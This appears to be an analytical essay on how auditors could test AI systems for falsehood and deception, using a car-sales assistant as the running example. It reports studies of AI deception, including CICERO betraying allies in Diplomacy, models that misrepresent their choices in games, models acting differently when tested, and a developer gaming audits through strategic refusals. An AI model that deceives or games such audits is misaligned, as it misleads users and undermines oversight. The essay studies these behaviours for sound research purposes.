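The certifier also needs to know that the dealer is running the version she tested. Evans and colleagues know of no general technical solution unless users trust some of the hardware or software involved, so certifiers might have to rely on occasional inspections and severe penalties for switching systems.

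Averages reveal little about the worst case, so evaluators can also try to provoke severe falsehoods. Systems like today's probably can't meet a rule against ever producing one, because they behave erratically on some inputs. Evans and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that a system must never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. Software could ask follow-up questions after every error and check whether the system corrects itself.

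Evaluators could also test calibration by checking that statements a system calls 90% likely are true about 90% of the time. But a system can pass this test and still do damage. If it assigns 90% to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one, it is perfectly calibrated, even if it chose the false statement for maximum effect.

### How well software does the checking

Nobody will check thousands of statements by hand for every system, so audits will depend heavily on automated fact-checkers. Huang and colleagues tested several on 621 claims from AI-written research reports in five fields. They classified each claim as supported or unsupported by the wider scientific literature, whether or not the report cited a source. The table shows how often each checker was right.

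| Type of checker | Accuracy | Estimated cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Four older tools that mostly match claims with short search results | 52.5–58.5% | Negligible |
| Two general research agents adapted for checking | 68–69% | $0.18–$0.62 |
| DeepFact-Eval, checking ten related claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, checking claims singly | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, running on the stronger model GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not reported |

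About 60% of these claims were supported, so a program that approved everything would have scored about as well as the best of the older tools. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant papers, and then uses detailed questions to examine each one. They tested it on a benchmark whose answers experts had revised after reviewing earlier verdicts, including some from DeepFact-Eval itself. This may inflate its score, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can gradually fit a benchmark to one checker.

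An error rate of 13% is a problem when falsehoods are rare. With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval wrongly rejected about 8% of supported claims. At that rate, a certifier who ran it on 3,000 true statements would have about 240 false alarms to investigate. It also approved roughly a fifth of the unsupported claims, judging from its published precision and recall, so a clean sample of 3,000 would put the upper limit on the rate of falsehoods at about 0.125% instead of 0.1%. Both error rates might be lower for ordinary conversations, since Huang and colleagues picked important and risky claims.

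"Unsupported" also covers more than "false". Huang and colleagues grouped together claims that the literature contradicts and claims on which it is inconclusive. *DeepResearchEval* uses a separate "Unknown" label, which suits a ban on falsehoods better, since a company should not be penalized just because a search found nothing.

Performance also depends on how the software presents the evidence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) examined the length of a model's input and the position of the relevant passage within it, and concluded that having the right evidence is not enough if the input is badly organised. Two auditors could therefore run the same checker on the same documents and get different verdicts if they organised the input differently.

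Human experts may not do better on their own. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level training, let each choose the reports they felt most confident about, and hid claims with known answers among the other claims. The experts judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors, such as a misattributed citation or an overgeneralised finding. The experts therefore seem to have accepted many of the errors.

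The same experts were much more accurate when reviewing AI verdicts, reaching 90.9% after three rounds of comparing their own answers with evidence from progressively stronger checkers. Experts usually switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, but they also switched about one time in six when they were right and the AI was wrong. When both were wrong, no expert found the correct answer. The experts saw the same claims in every round, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity.

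Evans and colleagues had suggested a similar process, in which cheap public software checks mildly suspicious statements and an exhaustive investigation covers the few that remain uncertain. The investigation would need a budget. Huang and colleagues' benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work and covers only 944 claims from 20 reports.

### When the answer key is wrong

An audit can also fail because the official answer is wrong. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, and each has a definite answer. Yet in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review was still under way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set.

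An error in the answer key can make a correct answer look false. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had correctly answered one public problem as written, but its author had intended a different problem. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, the June correction changed how far the scores could be trusted but not which models were ahead. That may not reassure a company subject to a truthfulness standard, which has to stay below a fixed limit whatever its rank among competitors.

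Huang and colleagues found similar problems when they ran DeepFact-Eval on two older fact-checking benchmarks and examined the cases where it disagreed with the official answers. They attributed more than half of the disagreements to ambiguous claims, mismatched evidence and similar defects in the benchmarks. After the review, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one benchmark and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other. But reviewing just the disagreements can only raise the score, because it leaves out claims that DeepFact-Eval and the official answers both got wrong.

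If a regulator's reference answers were wrong, it would fine companies for true statements. Evans and colleagues want developers to be able to present evidence for a challenged statement, and many verdicts to be provisional, so that evaluators can re-examine them without a new complaint. Where possible, evaluators would reverse a penalty if the statement later turned out to be true.

### Claims about the system's own work

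AI systems also make claims about things they have just done, such as "The script removes duplicate records." These should be among the easiest statements to audit, since the checker can read the script or run it.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) compared what models wrote about their code with what the code did. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict, for example, how likely a child is to come to harm if social workers don't investigate. Some children in past records did better because they received help, so a program trained on all the records will underestimate the risk to similar children who get no help. One remedy is to train it only on cases where nobody intervened.

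When the prompt gave no hint of this problem, the five newest models often mentioned it in their explanations and then ignored it in their code. This happened in 57% of responses about child welfare, 40% about healthcare and 14% about employment.

Many of those explanations may have contained no falsehood. "Past decisions affected these outcomes" is true even if the program does nothing about it. Some responses also disclosed that the code predicted outcomes under past decisions. A falsity audit would catch only an explanation that claimed the code had fixed the problem. A hurried reader might still assume that a model has dealt with a problem it describes, and experts do defer to these systems. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

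### Credibility, truth and control

Critics of truthfulness standards object that adjudicators can measure only credibility, meaning whether a statement convinces them after as much investigation as they can do. A rule that officially requires truth will then reward any statement that convinces the adjudicator, and it may be easier to train a system to sound right than to be right. Specialists missed planted errors in Huang and colleagues' study, which suggests that a system could pass without being right. Critics would rather call compliant systems "credible", so that users don't trust them more than the tests justify.

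Evans and colleagues concede part of this, which is why their rule refers to statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The gap between credibility and truth is also tiny when the adjudicator has the inspection certificate in front of her, but it could be enormous when she is judging a system that understands the subject better than she does.

A rule against deception wouldn't remove the need to determine what is false. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define deception as manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs, and acknowledge that falsity is hard to determine in practice. Views on whether many claims are true have changed over time and still differ between societies.

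Whoever decides what counts as false also gains power over what AI systems may say. Evans and colleagues warn of this danger, mentioning the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and describe how a government might appoint sympathetic adjudicators whose early verdicts would become precedents. If developers then trained automated judges on those verdicts, the bias could outlast the people who introduced it.

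Their main safeguard is the freedom to dissent with a caveat, and they would treat any ban on such dissent as a warning sign. They also want adjudicators to rely on evidence instead of precedent, and consider dividing the work among several bodies so that no single group controls the result. But more bodies make it more likely that somebody captures at least one, so they also consider decentralised arrangements modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets.

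Critics reply that capture is likely unless something prevents it. Governments and companies have much to gain from controlling AI speech, and careful truth-seekers have no special advantage in the contest for that control. Capture can also happen without a conspiracy. If almost everyone holds a false belief and would hate to give it up, a company whose AI system correctly denies it will face public anger and may quietly train the system to agree. The system will then have to deny other truths to stay consistent.

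Evans and colleagues answer that some rules about AI falsehoods will probably develop anyway, so careful thought now makes good rules more likely. Limiting enforcement to severe falsehoods also keeps adjudicators away from most political disputes. This limit doesn't help when well-informed people agree on something false. A system could then state the truth only after announcing that the adjudicators would probably consider it false, and many readers would stop reading there.

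## Checking whether a statement deceives

The verdict of a deception audit may change if readers overlook a caveat, because it depends on what they end up believing. A falsity audit gives the same verdict whether or not they notice the caveat. According to Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, an observer needs an accepted meaning for a message to call it a lie, and a model of how the audience interprets it to call it deceptive.

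Auditors who have established the facts about the car therefore also need to know what the buyer inferred, what she would have believed otherwise and, under some definitions, whether the assistant intended her to believe something false.

### What the listener inferred

Auditors can ask the buyer how likely engine trouble seemed to her during the conversation, but they can't check her answer against the transcript. By the time she complains, she knows about the two repairs and may want her money back, so even a sincere answer may be a reconstruction.

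Other readers are a better source. Auditors could show the conversation to a few dozen people who know nothing about the car and ask how likely it is that the engine has had trouble. They should mix in questions about the tyres and the number of owners, because readers asked only about the engine would know where to look for the trick. This measures what the words suggest to most people, but it can miss what they suggested to this buyer, who may have talked to the assistant for twenty minutes and told it that she knows nothing about cars. If many buyers use software that shortens the assistant's answers and cuts the caveats, the panel should read the shortened answers.

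Panels are slow, so researchers have tried simulating the listener. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models hold conversations in which the speaker pursued a goal, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. Another model then estimated what the listener believed about each relevant feature, such as the size of the house. "Belief misalignment" is the increase in the listener's total error over the conversation, divided by the number of turns the speaker took.

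Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of these conversations were on a scale of 1 to 5. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of the speaker's false statements. The gap is uncertain with so few conversations. If each conversation counts as one independent observation, the 95% ranges are about 0.67 to 0.87 and 0.42 to 0.75. Still, tracking the listener's beliefs seems to match what people mean by deception better than counting falsehoods does.

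But the raters judged how deceptive the speaker was, not what they would have believed in the listener's place, so the study doesn't show how closely a simulated buyer's beliefs match a human buyer's. Abdulhai and colleagues also made their listeners trusting and didn't instruct them to suspect the other side. But a person who asks about the engine and hears about an inspection may notice the change of subject.

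Sometimes the inference has nothing to do with the meaning of the words. Critics of truthfulness standards imagine a user who believes that a system will say "Kittens are cute" only if somebody has launched a nuclear weapon. The system knows that nobody has, and says it anyway. Neither checking whether kittens are cute nor looking for a second meaning would reveal the deception, because the user drew her conclusion from the fact that the system said the sentence. A panel that didn't know what the user believed would clear the system, and the transcript might contain no trace of that belief. The inspection reply is a milder case, since the buyer learns something from hearing it as the answer to her question.

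### What she would have believed otherwise

Auditors can express the effect of a statement as a difference between two errors:

deceptive effect = |truth − belief after the statement| − |truth − belief under the baseline|

The engine has had trouble, so the truth is 1. The buyer's belief is the probability she gives to this. Suppose she put it at 30% before the reply and 10% after. Her error rose from 0.7 to 0.9, so the reply had a deceptive effect of 0.2.

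That calculation follows Abdulhai and colleagues in using her earlier belief as the baseline, which amounts to comparing the reply with silence. Other baselines give different results. The table is based on the assumption that she would have become suspicious if the seller had refused to discuss repairs, been convinced by a full answer, and believed a flat lie.

| What the assistant might have done instead | Her belief in engine trouble | Her error | Deceptive effect of the inspection reply |
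|---|---|---|---|
| Said nothing, leaving her belief as it was | 30% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Refused to discuss repairs | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Told her about both repairs | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Given the evasive answer that rival assistants give | 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Said "No, never" | 2% | 0.98 | −0.08 |

If the rule prohibits any effect above 0.3, the assistant passes when auditors compare its reply with silence and fails when they compare it with a refusal. More evidence about the buyer can't settle which comparison is right, because the choice depends on what the assistant owed her. Auditors who compare the reply with silence assume the assistant had no duty to inform her, only a duty not to leave her worse informed. Comparing it with a full answer turns a rule against deception into a duty to disclose. Shi and colleagues make a related point, that omission is hard to test because researchers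 must first specify what the system should have said.

Refusal is a less fair baseline than it looks, because what a buyer learns from it depends on when the assistant refuses. If it refuses to discuss repairs on any car, her estimate of engine trouble stays at 30%. If it refuses for every car that has had engine trouble and for a quarter of the others, a buyer who knows this should raise her estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or about 63%. The deceptive effect of the inspection reply, measured against refusal, would then be 0.53 instead of 0.20. A developer can therefore improve its results by having the assistant refuse more often.

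Hedges can mislead for much the same reason, as when an assistant with the full service history says it can't vouch for the gearbox. A system can avoid misleading people this way by hedging or staying silent on all similar questions, whatever it knows, but auditors can't confirm from one conversation that it does so.

The measured size of a deception also depends on the scale. Subtracting probabilities treats a fall from 30% to 10% as equal to a fall from 90% to 70%. The LessWrong post *a criteron for deception* instead uses surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the truth. On that scale, the first fall adds about 1.10 to the buyer's surprise on learning of the repairs, and the second adds about 0.25. An auditor who worries most about people becoming nearly certain of something false has reason to prefer the logarithm. Under the post's criterion, a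 statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to leave the listener more surprised by the truth as the speaker understands it.

Auditors can't observe what a buyer would have believed without the reply, but they can estimate the average difference by randomly assigning readers to see the inspection reply, a refusal or a full answer, then comparing the groups' average beliefs. If readers' answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a conventional design needs about 36 readers per group to detect a 20-point difference and about 565 to detect a 5-point one. Auditors can therefore test a blatantly misleading reply with few readers, but an assistant that shifts each of a million buyers' beliefs by five points is much harder to detect by testing one reply at a time.

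### Statements that change several beliefs

The car calculation covers one belief, but most statements change several. Critics of truthfulness standards give the example "Steve is the kind of guy who'd wear slippers to a baseball game." Whether Steve would do that hardly matters. Listeners will revise their guesses about many things, such as how relaxed he is, whether he turns up on time and how he handles money.

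Suppose Steve is relaxed, punctual and careful with money, and an employer starts out at 50% on each. After hearing about the slippers, the employer is 90% sure that Steve is relaxed, 65% sure that he is often late and 60% sure that he is careless with money. The employer's error about his temperament has fallen by 0.4, while the errors about punctuality and money have risen by 0.15 and 0.1, so overall the employer knows Steve better than before. But if the job is opening a shop at seven every morning, punctuality matters most, and the statement has misled the employer about it.

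If auditors penalised every statement that made any of a listener's beliefs less accurate, almost no description of a person would pass. If they looked only at the total effect on the listener's beliefs, a speaker could hide one damaging false impression among several accurate ones. They could weight the beliefs by importance, but then somebody would have to decide what matters to each listener, and the same description of Steve may mislead an employer and help a neighbour.

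Belief misalignment adds up errors across features, so gains on some can cancel losses on others. It also divides the total by the number of turns the speaker takes, so a seller who misleads a buyer in one turn and then chats harmlessly for nine more gets a tenth of the score they would have had after the first turn. Auditors could drop the division and report each belief separately.

Several statements can also mislead a listener together even if each is acceptable alone. Suppose the dealer's assistant truthfully mentions the inspection, a lender's chatbot truthfully says that the last owner had the car serviced on schedule, and a review site's chatbot says, defensibly, that engines of this type seldom fail if properly serviced. The buyer's belief in engine trouble falls from 30% to 22%, then 15%, then 10%, so the three effects are 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05. If auditors ignore effects below 0.1,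 all three systems pass, although together they misled her by 0.2. Only someone who measured her belief at the beginning and the end would notice, and it would still be unclear which company was responsible.

The buyer's own assumptions can contribute to a false belief. If she already thinks that a car with past engine trouble can't pass an inspection, the assistant can lead her to believe this car has had none just by telling her that it passed. Auditors who judge the sentence without knowing what she assumed would find nothing wrong. The case for calling the reply deceptive is much stronger if the assistant knew what she assumed, but showing that it knew takes evidence about the assistant.

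### Whether the system aimed at the false belief

Written records occasionally show an intent to deceive. The dealer may have instructed the assistant never to mention repairs, or the system's other messages may reveal a plan. Park and colleagues found such a record for CICERO, a system Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England protection if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that England was ready to be attacked. Because the agreement with Germany came first, CICERO can't have made the promise in good faith and changed course later. A sales assistant talking to one buyer rarely leaves such a record.

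Auditors can check for deception by changing the incentives and seeing whether the answers change. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, did this with 18 language models. Each model played a game in which it chose one of two options and sent the other player a message, and the other player then chose. The researchers never told the models to deceive. They compared a competitive game, where misleading the opponent could earn the model points, with games where it was of little or no use. In another version, the other player had already chosen, so the message could not influence anything. Every model misrepresented its choice under some conditions, and the models generally did so more often where it could benefit them.

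The same method would suit the car assistant. Auditors could ask it about engine trouble in four situations, combining a clean or bad service history with instructions to maximise sales or simply to inform. They could add a fifth in which the buyer has already paid. If the assistant evades the question only when the history is bad and a sale is at stake, a chance failure to find the records is a poor explanation.

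One limit of the method is that Taylor and Bergen count a message as deceptive only if it conveys the opposite of the truth, so auditors looking for misleading truths would also have to decide which true answers count as evasive. Another is that advanced models may change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, according to evidence cited by Shi and colleagues.

Even a clear result on the incentive test may not show intent. Shi and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for systems that pursue an objective, represent misleading someone as a way to advance it, and choose their output for that reason. An assistant whose training rewarded whatever it said before a sale could have learned to mention inspections when the history is bad without representing the buyer's beliefs at all. The test would give the same result for this assistant as for a strategically deceptive one.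 To tell them apart, researchers can read a model's written reasoning, compare its stated intentions with its actions, or examine its internal activations, though the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### What an auditor must prove under each definition

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) sets out a definition of deception that Ward had developed with other researchers. It uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of the chance events, decisions and pay-offs in a game, with arrows showing what influences what. Player S deceives player T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S doesn't believe it.

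The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. T believes a claim if T acts as though T had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently if T had observed that it was false. S intends an outcome if S would have been willing to follow a different policy had that outcome been guaranteed.

Their example is an army that is strong 90% of the time. It gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army but can see only whether the army defends or retreats.

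The army does best by defending whether it is strong or weak, and the enemy does best by attacking only if the army retreats. A weak army gets 2 points if it defends and 1 if it retreats, because retreating reveals its weakness and provokes an attack. The enemy holds back as it would against a strong army, and it would have attacked if it had known the army was weak, so it falsely believes that the army is strong. If the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak army would retreat and get 3 points, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. It therefore deceives the enemy without making any statement.

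For the car assistant, the corresponding test is whether it would give a plain answer if the sale were already certain. Auditors can apply this test without settling whether the assistant has a mind, but they need to know its pay-offs and choose an honest policy to compare it with. Sahbane and colleagues check for deception by going through every possible situation, which works in a toy game, but they warn that this might become intractable in larger ones.

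The definition can also have odd results. A buyer who would pay the same price whatever the engine's history has no belief about that history in this sense, so nobody can deceive her about it. Conversely, suppose a buyer already wrongly believes that the engine is sound, and the assistant, which doesn't share that belief, intentionally gets her to buy by offering a discount. All three conditions hold, even though nothing the assistant said affected her belief.

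Park and colleagues call an AI deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs, and they don't require proof of intent. They argue that their examples are too regular to be coincidences. Their reply to the objection that a language model only plays roles is that it can still adopt deceptive ones. To apply this test to an AI that sells products, auditors would have to show that many buyers came away with false beliefs and that this happened mostly where it helped sales. Logs from several thousand conversations might be enough evidence, but one buyer couldn't prove it with a single transcript.

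In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines deception without referring to the speaker's mental states. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move its audience's beliefs away from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think about it. They don't have to reason well, because Tarsney wants conditions that researchers could come close to creating.

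Tarsney avoids measuring deception by distance from the truth because he worries about paternalism. A system that aimed only at giving people justified beliefs might hide evidence about vaccine side effects so that they reached the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. His definition instead compares people's beliefs with what they would conclude after seeing that evidence. This also means auditors don't have to rule on contested facts themselves.

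Auditors have to measure three sets of beliefs: what people think beforehand, what they think after reading the system's output, and what they think after a proper investigation. Tarsney calls this "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He estimates that a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce customised variants of it. He suggests doing the research once per generation of AI and using the results to train automated checkers.

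Tarsney uses "available" information to mean information available to humanity as a whole, such as what is on the public internet. This excludes a dealer's private service history. Suppose everything public about this car would lead the buyer to put the chance of engine trouble at 15%. The inspection reply moves her from 30% to 10%, which is closer to 15%, so it isn't deceptive under this definition even though it takes her further from the truth. Auditors could fix this by also counting any records the system could consult as available.

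Tarsney's definition of deception doesn't require showing intent. Park and colleagues' definition doesn't require it in practice, because evidence of a pattern can be used instead, although Tarsney thinks the definition arguably still attributes intentions to the system. The causal-game definition does require showing intent, but experiments can test for intent as it defines it.

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) objects that behavioural definitions such as Tarsney's, which leave out intent, cover simple, less dangerous cases along with the kind that could threaten human control of AI, and that they give researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. Berger proposes that a system strategically deceives someone if it represents a claim as false, wants the person to believe the claim, expects its behaviour to bring that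 about, and acts for those reasons. "Represents" and "wants" here mean having any internal states that guide behaviour in the right way, and Berger argues that even a thermostat has very limited states of this kind.

An auditor would have to prove more under Berger's definition than under any of the others. The extra proof may be worthwhile for researchers studying whether a powerful system is scheming against its developers. But a buyer who overpaid for a car loses the same amount whether the assistant represented her beliefs or had only learned which sentences sell cars. If intent matters in her case, it matters more for how severely to penalise the dealer than for whether she was misled.

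### The case for a reasonable-listener test

Auditors could avoid most of these difficulties by asking whether the reply would leave an ordinary buyer who asked this question substantially further from the truth about it than no reply would. They wouldn't have to reconstruct what this particular buyer believed or what the assistant was aiming at. Courts already do something similar when they consider how reasonable consumers would understand an advertisement.

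Limiting the test to the question the buyer asked avoids much of the problem with Steve's slippers, since her question shows which belief matters. Measuring beliefs at the end of a conversation catches a falsehood that one system conveys over several statements. Using silence as the baseline suits a rule that, like Evans and colleagues' standard, lets a system decline to answer, because declining is then a safe option. The assistant would still have to decline consistently, so that its refusals don't mislead anyone.

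Gathering the evidence could also take few readers. Detecting the 20-point shift in the car example would take roughly 70, split into two groups. Evans and colleagues, who chose a narrower target, imagine an independent firm, the "AI Auditors", that specialises in judging whether conversations were misleading. If the firm published its verdicts, developers could learn what to expect.

Developers could also run simulated listeners before release. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to reduce its belief misalignment, and it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a comparable standard model, although success at its task fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Their result shows that software can apply a listener-based measure often enough to train on it. A model trained this way might still learn to mislead people in ways the simulated listener misses, so auditors would have to check the results with human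 readers.

Because the test uses silence as its baseline, it does not protect a buyer who was already sure that the engine was sound from a reply that kept her sure. It also misses private signals like the one about kittens, because an ordinary reader would not notice them, and it has no fixed truth to measure against on questions such as the minimum wage. It works best when a user asks a direct question, the system can look up the answer, and the reply changes most readers' beliefs a great deal.

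Deception is harder to check for in personalised conversations. An assistant with information about a buyer who is anxious, has never owned a car and trusts official certificates can choose a sentence that would mislead her and few others. Auditors could recruit readers who resemble her and show them everything she saw, but they would need to know what information the assistant had about her, and finding enough such readers for each complaint would be expensive.

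## How often judges agree on falsity and on misleadingness

The case for a literal-truth standard depends partly on the assumption that auditors agree more often about whether a reply is false than about whether it is misleading. Agreement matters because auditors who contradict one another can't all be right. Researchers can test the assumption by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges reach the same verdict on the same item.

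### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high even when the judges often disagree about which items are wrong. Suppose two auditors check the same 1,000 statements by the car assistant, each flags 50, and they agree on 94% of the statements. Then both flagged the same 20 statements, each flagged 30 that the other accepted, and both accepted the remaining 920. Each auditor flagged only 40% of the statements that the other flagged.

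Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that the judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two auditors who each flagged 5% of statements at random would both flag 0.25% of them and both accept 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance. If two auditors with those flag rates agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common convention calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the measure to more than two judges.

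One weakness of kappa is that it drops when nearly every item belongs to one category. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of how well AI models handle Persian idioms, had two native speakers label each model's outputs as correct, incorrect or made up. They agreed on 94% of the outputs from Qwen3-235B and 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1, but kappa was only 0.58 for Qwen, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4.1. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement on Qwen's outputs and 47% on GPT-4.1's. *FFE-Hallu* attributes the high raw agreement on Qwen to fabrications that were easy to spot, but much of it may only reflect how common one label was.

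Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) gives both figures because kappa becomes unstable when one category dominates. For the two car auditors, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, which gives a score of about 0.93. The same verdicts look excellent on AC1 but only fair on kappa. A dealer facing a penalty mostly cares whether a second auditor would confirm the flag, and kappa is more informative about that.

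### Several questions about the same texts

The best comparison would have judges assess both falsity and misleadingness in the same outputs. No study seems to have done this, but Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, come close. They trained language models on misleading Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

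Two annotators then labelled 240 texts about the fires without knowing how the model behind each one had been trained.

| Question about each text | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it say that people were arrested for arson? | 100% | 1.00 |
| Does it give a wrong number of people charged with lighting fires on purpose? | 100% | 1.00 |
| Does it give an unsupported figure for how much a cause contributed? | 99.6% | 0.80 |
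| Does it base a recommendation on an unsupported premise? | 97.5% | 0.68 |
| Does it overstate anyone's legal status? | 90.8% | 0.56 |
| Does it respond to the question? | 52.5% | 0.12 |

The annotators always agreed on what the texts explicitly asserted, but less often on whether the texts exaggerated. The 90.8% agreement on legal status is weaker than it looks. If the two annotators flagged equally many texts, each flagged about 28, and they had only about 17 in common.

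The question about responding comes closest to the fault in the inspection reply, which avoids what the buyer asked. Annotators' agreement on it was barely better than chance. But some of the texts were repetitive or incoherent, so it may have been hard to say what they were responding to, and Tian and Rizoiu draw no conclusions from those labels. All 240 texts concern one news story, and annotators were not asked what a reader would end up believing. The study supports the idea that judges agree best about explicit assertions, but it doesn't measure the gap between the two standards.

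*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found no such gap. Three computer science students read 385 AI-written misinformation texts and judged whether each kept the false fact it was built around and whether it used the style of misinformation the researchers assigned to it. All three agreed on 56.4% of the texts when judging the false fact and 56.9% when judging the style, with average kappas of 0.25 and 0.27. They agreed no more often on the false fact, although recognising a given false fact in a passage sounds like the easier task.

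### Disagreement about facts

Judges agree well on factual questions when they have the answer in front of them. In *DEER*, two evaluators judged whether a cited source supported each of 100 claims, and their kappa was 0.80. Annotators in Tian and Rizoiu's study agreed on how to sort 656 of 660 answers to questions about capital cities.

Judges find it harder to agree about political news. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experienced fact-checkers judged about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39, even after software had removed vague claims and split up compound ones. The fact-checkers could also search for evidence, and they had guidelines to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it.

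In their written reasons, the judges mostly agreed about the evidence but disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that most states openly regard the structure of the UN Security Council as having a serious legitimacy problem. Experts can know the same diplomatic statements and still disagree about whether they amount to "most states". Anyone enforcing a ban on falsehoods would have to settle many questions like this, unless the ban covered only severe cases.

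Wilde and colleagues also asked experts whether about 160 AI answers were politically neutral, and alpha was 0.72. The 95% confidence interval for this result, 0.60 to 0.83, doesn't overlap with the interval for the earlier one, 0.26 to 0.51. Defenders of a literal-truth standard would expect the opposite order. The neutrality judges followed a flowchart that sorted the user's question by type and then gave rules for that type, such as correcting a loaded premise without overcorrecting it.

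Assessing neutrality and assessing non-deception both require judging framing and omission. The two standards still differ, because a slanted answer may leave nobody with a false belief and a neutral one may mislead. The result suggests that experts with specific rules can judge framing at least as consistently as facts, but the comparison is imperfect because the experts judged different items for the two questions.

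Better evidence doesn't always make judges agree. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, five experts judged the same five claims using the same research abstracts. The researchers had revised the task several times in response to the experts' comments, but agreement remained low. In 20 of the 25 verdicts, the expert found no relevant abstract. The study is tiny, and its researchers warn against generalising from it, but it shows that experts can disagree about whether evidence is even relevant to a claim.

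### How test sets flatter the judges

Researchers often build factual test sets from claims with clear answers, which makes falsity look easier to judge than it is in ordinary use. When Huang and colleagues needed true claims to test their experts, they chose narrow ones with explicit citations, such as a particular statistic, and avoided broad claims that a method was the best available. They needed to be sure of the answers, but an auditor can't limit a chatbot to narrow claims.

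The proportion of false claims matters too. Wilde and colleagues made 20% of their test claims unsupported to measure performance on both supported and unsupported claims. The average share of false claims in the answers of the four AI systems they tested ranged from 0.85% to 4.3%.

Suppose two judges each catch 80% of false claims, wrongly reject 5% of true ones, and make their errors independently. If 20% of the claims are false, their kappa is about 0.56. If 2% are false, it is about 0.18, although the judges' error rates are the same, because most of the claims they flag are now true and they rarely flag the same true claim. Kappa would fall in the same way for judgments of misleadingness, so comparing the two standards is fair only if violations are equally common in both samples.

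### Disagreement about misleading replies

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest agreement on misleadingness. Its 1,200 online participants each read a definition of one form of "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth, and judged whether one AI reply contained it. The study covered four forms and 30 replies, so ten people judged each combination. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11 for paltering, 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims, and 0.03 for "weasel words", meaning vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement.

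However, participants saw only the user's question and the AI's reply. One of the study's examples of paltering is a statement that a fund has historically performed well, which leaves out its high risks. A reader who doesn't know about the risks can only guess that something is missing. Auditors investigating the car assistant would have the service history, so they should find it easier to agree. Participants also agreed only slightly more about unverified claims, which are closer to ordinary fact-checking, so the low figures may be due more to brief, untrained judgments than to anything specific to paltering.

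A larger panel can compensate for unreliable individuals. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, if single judges have reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If we treat alpha as r, which is only approximate, ten people judging paltering would reach a reliability of about 0.55, and it would take 33 to reach 0.80. The fact-checkers in *NewsBench* would need a panel of seven to reach 0.80. But the formula assumes that disagreement is random noise. If a reply misleads novices but not mechanics, adding judges will measure that split more precisely without removing it.

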